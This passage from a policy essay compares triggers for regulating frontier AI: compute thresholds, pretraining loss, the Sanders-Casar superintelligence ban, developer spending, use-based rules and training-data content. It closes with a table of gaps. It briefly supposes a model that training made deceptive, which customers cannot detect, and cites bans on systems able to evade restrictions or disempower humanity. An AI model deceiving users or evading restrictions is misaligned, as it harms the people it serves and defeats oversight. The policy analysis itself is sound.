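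A lower threshold would also cover many more ordinary models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that a threshold of this kind would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

### A cheap first filter

The best reason to keep counting training operations is that a developer can estimate the total from the planned numbers of weights and tokens, before there is any model to test. The estimate costs almost nothing, and it doesn't depend on how hard testers try or whether a model recognises a test. The count only has to work as a filter for models that deserve a closer look, so flagging a few harmless ones does little damage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

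Updating the threshold is hard because it can follow either the largest models or a fixed level of danger. Legislators would raise it to follow the largest models as training runs grow, but they would have to divide it by six each year to keep covering every model at least as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations today. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10²², low enough to include the published-papers model and many harmless ones.

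People can also disagree about what to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), asks whether the total should include operations that another model used to generate training data, failed runs that a developer restarts, and learning that continues after a model's release. Legislators could settle each point, but American states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to design training runs that stay just below the threshold.

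### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model itself by its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text after pre-training. Each company could adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

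Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for things like solving science problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Loss on general text would also be a poor guide to the capabilities of the published-papers model, which might predict newspaper articles badly and chemistry papers very well.

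A law could instead name dangerous skills and apply once a test finds one in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those skills or disclose them, although the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about frontier models. Compulsory tests would weaken that incentive, but the law would need another criterion for who has to run them.

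### A ban on "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest in regulating ability directly. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

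The bill also lists six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to stored weights even if the developer obtained the training data lawfully. A new federal department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

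Del Schlangen argues in *Reason* that the ban would cover AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It is debatable whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the bill sets no minimum degree of automation.

This reading of the text is convincing. The sponsors might answer that they mean to stop current development, since the bill also pauses work on advanced AI until the new department has set rules. But a ban on possession would also affect people who aren't developing anything, such as someone who downloaded an open-weight model before the law passed. If that person tried to remove a banned trait, no accepted test could prove that it was gone.

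In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposes the bill because he thinks its permanent ban goes too far. He could accept a temporary pause. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

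### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to the developer. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such spending changes more slowly than models do, and legislators can follow it more easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank manages them badly. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it.

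Company-based rules can deal with dangers that no single model presents. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that knows no secrets about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows some. Each might pass its own test, but together they could be dangerous. A supervisor of the whole company could also ask how the company protects valuable algorithms and whether it checks employees for signs of sabotage.

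A developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, with an extra report before any major decision. The supervisor would then not have to decide when a change to the weights produces a new model, and the reports would cover models that the public has never used. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

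Some of the information for such reports already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) go further and propose limiting the total compute a company spends on improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work towards the limit by mistake than let a company escape it by relabelling its research.

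A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control.

The larger gap is among those who spend too little to be covered. Training the published-papers model would cost about $560,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the sample trigger, and someone who downloads a capable model may have spent nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based system might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, for which "we do not have any very good answer". They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which could help regardless of who holds the model.

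### Waiting for a use

A use-based rule applies in the setting where harm might occur, such as a hospital, a bank or a hiring office. It suits general skills because it does not restrict their harmless uses. It can also apply to anyone with a downloaded copy of the model, whom a rule for developers does not cover.

In practice, these rules can apply broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. An algorithm that chooses who sees a job advertisement might qualify, so a company that posted a vacancy on social media could have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which it did not build and could not inspect.

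Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. If training has made a model deceptive, a customer usually cannot detect this and may be the person it deceives. Nor do rules about use require the Dublin company to protect weights that nobody is using from theft, and a thief who copies them will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. A legislature could make careless storage an offence, but it would then be regulating possession rather than use.

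### Judging a model by what it learned from

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that lawmakers have neglected datasets. They first note that the labels "frontier", "foundation" and "dual-use" in existing policies have no agreed meaning, and that the compute thresholds attached to them differ tenfold.

They then show that a small specialised model can beat a larger general one. On a standard test of outlining objects in pictures, UniLSeg, with 170 million weights, scored 81.7, while PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion weights, scored 73.4. People can use object outlining to assess damaged buildings or choose military targets. One comparison cannot show how often smaller models do better, but it illustrates why the published-papers model might plan experiments better than a chatbot a hundred times its size.

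The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral sequences are more direct evidence that the contents of a dataset can help predict whether a model trained on it will have a particular skill.

A rule based on this idea would differ from existing data-use rules because it would depend on what a model could learn from the data, regardless of who owned them. For instance, it could require developers to test any model, whatever its size, that was trained on a large collection of virus sequences. The rule would work less well for skills that don't come from an identifiable part of the dataset, which may include experiment planning. Gupta and colleagues also count the information a model receives after training, such as documents in a prompt. This makes sense scientifically, but a law triggered by such information would cover almost every business that connects a chatbot to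 its own files.

### Objections to controlling what anyone may hold

Some critics object to any control over holding a capability, whatever triggers it. The published papers are lawful to read, and a chemist who had read them all could lawfully know as much as the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that restrictions on possessing powerful models would pose serious risks to personal liberty. The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the Sanders-Casar bill partly because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research.

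A defender of oversight can reply that a model differs from a chemist because anyone can copy the model's file in minutes, and each copy will work for whoever has it. A duty to guard the weights and test for a few severe harms would leave people free to read the papers, discuss them and do research with the model. This reply is enough to justify requiring testing and security, but it is a much weaker argument for a ban on publishing weights. Such a ban would prevent outside researchers from studying the weights and might violate the First Amendment.

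Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from competition. 龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* that critics accused Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors, especially developers of open models, when it called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that such companies contain people who are sincerely worried as well as marketers and lawyers. He may be right, but rules proposed sincerely can still ruin a small competitor that cannot afford the required tests.

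Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger answers this objection by exempting small companies, but it also exempts the Dublin company. A government could instead pay for small developers' tests and require testing based on how dangerous a model is, regardless of its developer's wealth.

The objection about state power is the hardest to answer. An agency that decides which skills models may have also influences what millions of people can learn from them, and its list of dangerous subjects could grow. Governments already use such power. China tests which questions chatbots refuse, and a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

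A statute can limit this power by naming the harms it covers, requiring the test procedure to be published and letting developers appeal to a court. The secret framework under Executive Order 14409 has no published test procedure. Companies hold the same power if the matter is left to them, as when Anthropic alone chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. But a customer refused by one company can try another, while a government's refusal may apply to every company. That is a good reason to confine compulsory limits to the most serious harms.

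### Triggers that can work together

Each trigger misses different cases.

| Trigger | The published-papers model | A downloaded copy of a capable model | A large developer's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | The original developer may have duties, but not the person who downloaded it | Covered if the law applies before release and the training run was large enough |
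| Spending above $1 billion a year | Not covered | Not covered, unless a large developer holds the copy | Covered |
| Training data on dangerous subjects | Covered if the papers include enough of them | The original developer may have duties, but not the person who downloaded it | Covered if the developer used such data |
| A dangerous skill found in a test | Covered if someone runs the test | Covered in principle, but an overseer may not know who has it | Covered if someone runs the test |
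| Harmful use | Covered once somebody misuses it | Covered once somebody misuses it | Covered if the rules include the company's own use |

A law's reach depends as much on how it combines its triggers as on which triggers it includes. California's main duties apply only when the training run and the developer's revenue are both large, so a model is exempt if either condition isn't met. If a law instead applied whenever any one of several conditions was met, a model would be exempt only if it met none of them. That law would also cover more harmless models, so its first duty should be easy to meet, such as registering the model and running a short test.

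Most of the triggers can apply at different stages. High spending could bring a company under general supervision. Compute or the subject of the training data could determine which other developers must test their models, and the test results could determine how closely they must guard the weights. Rules on use would apply to everyone, including people with downloaded copies.

A law cannot exempt all small developers and also promise to cover every dangerous model. Severe penalties merely because a model has a dangerous skill would discourage developers from testing for it, unless those who promptly reported a bad result had time to secure the model or remove the skill without punishment.

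Even a good combination would miss some models. Suppose a law used the lower compute threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggest for dangerous subjects to decide which models must be tested. The Dublin company would have to test a model trained mainly on toxicology papers, but not one trained mainly on ordinary laboratory methods, even though the second model might be just as good at planning experiments.
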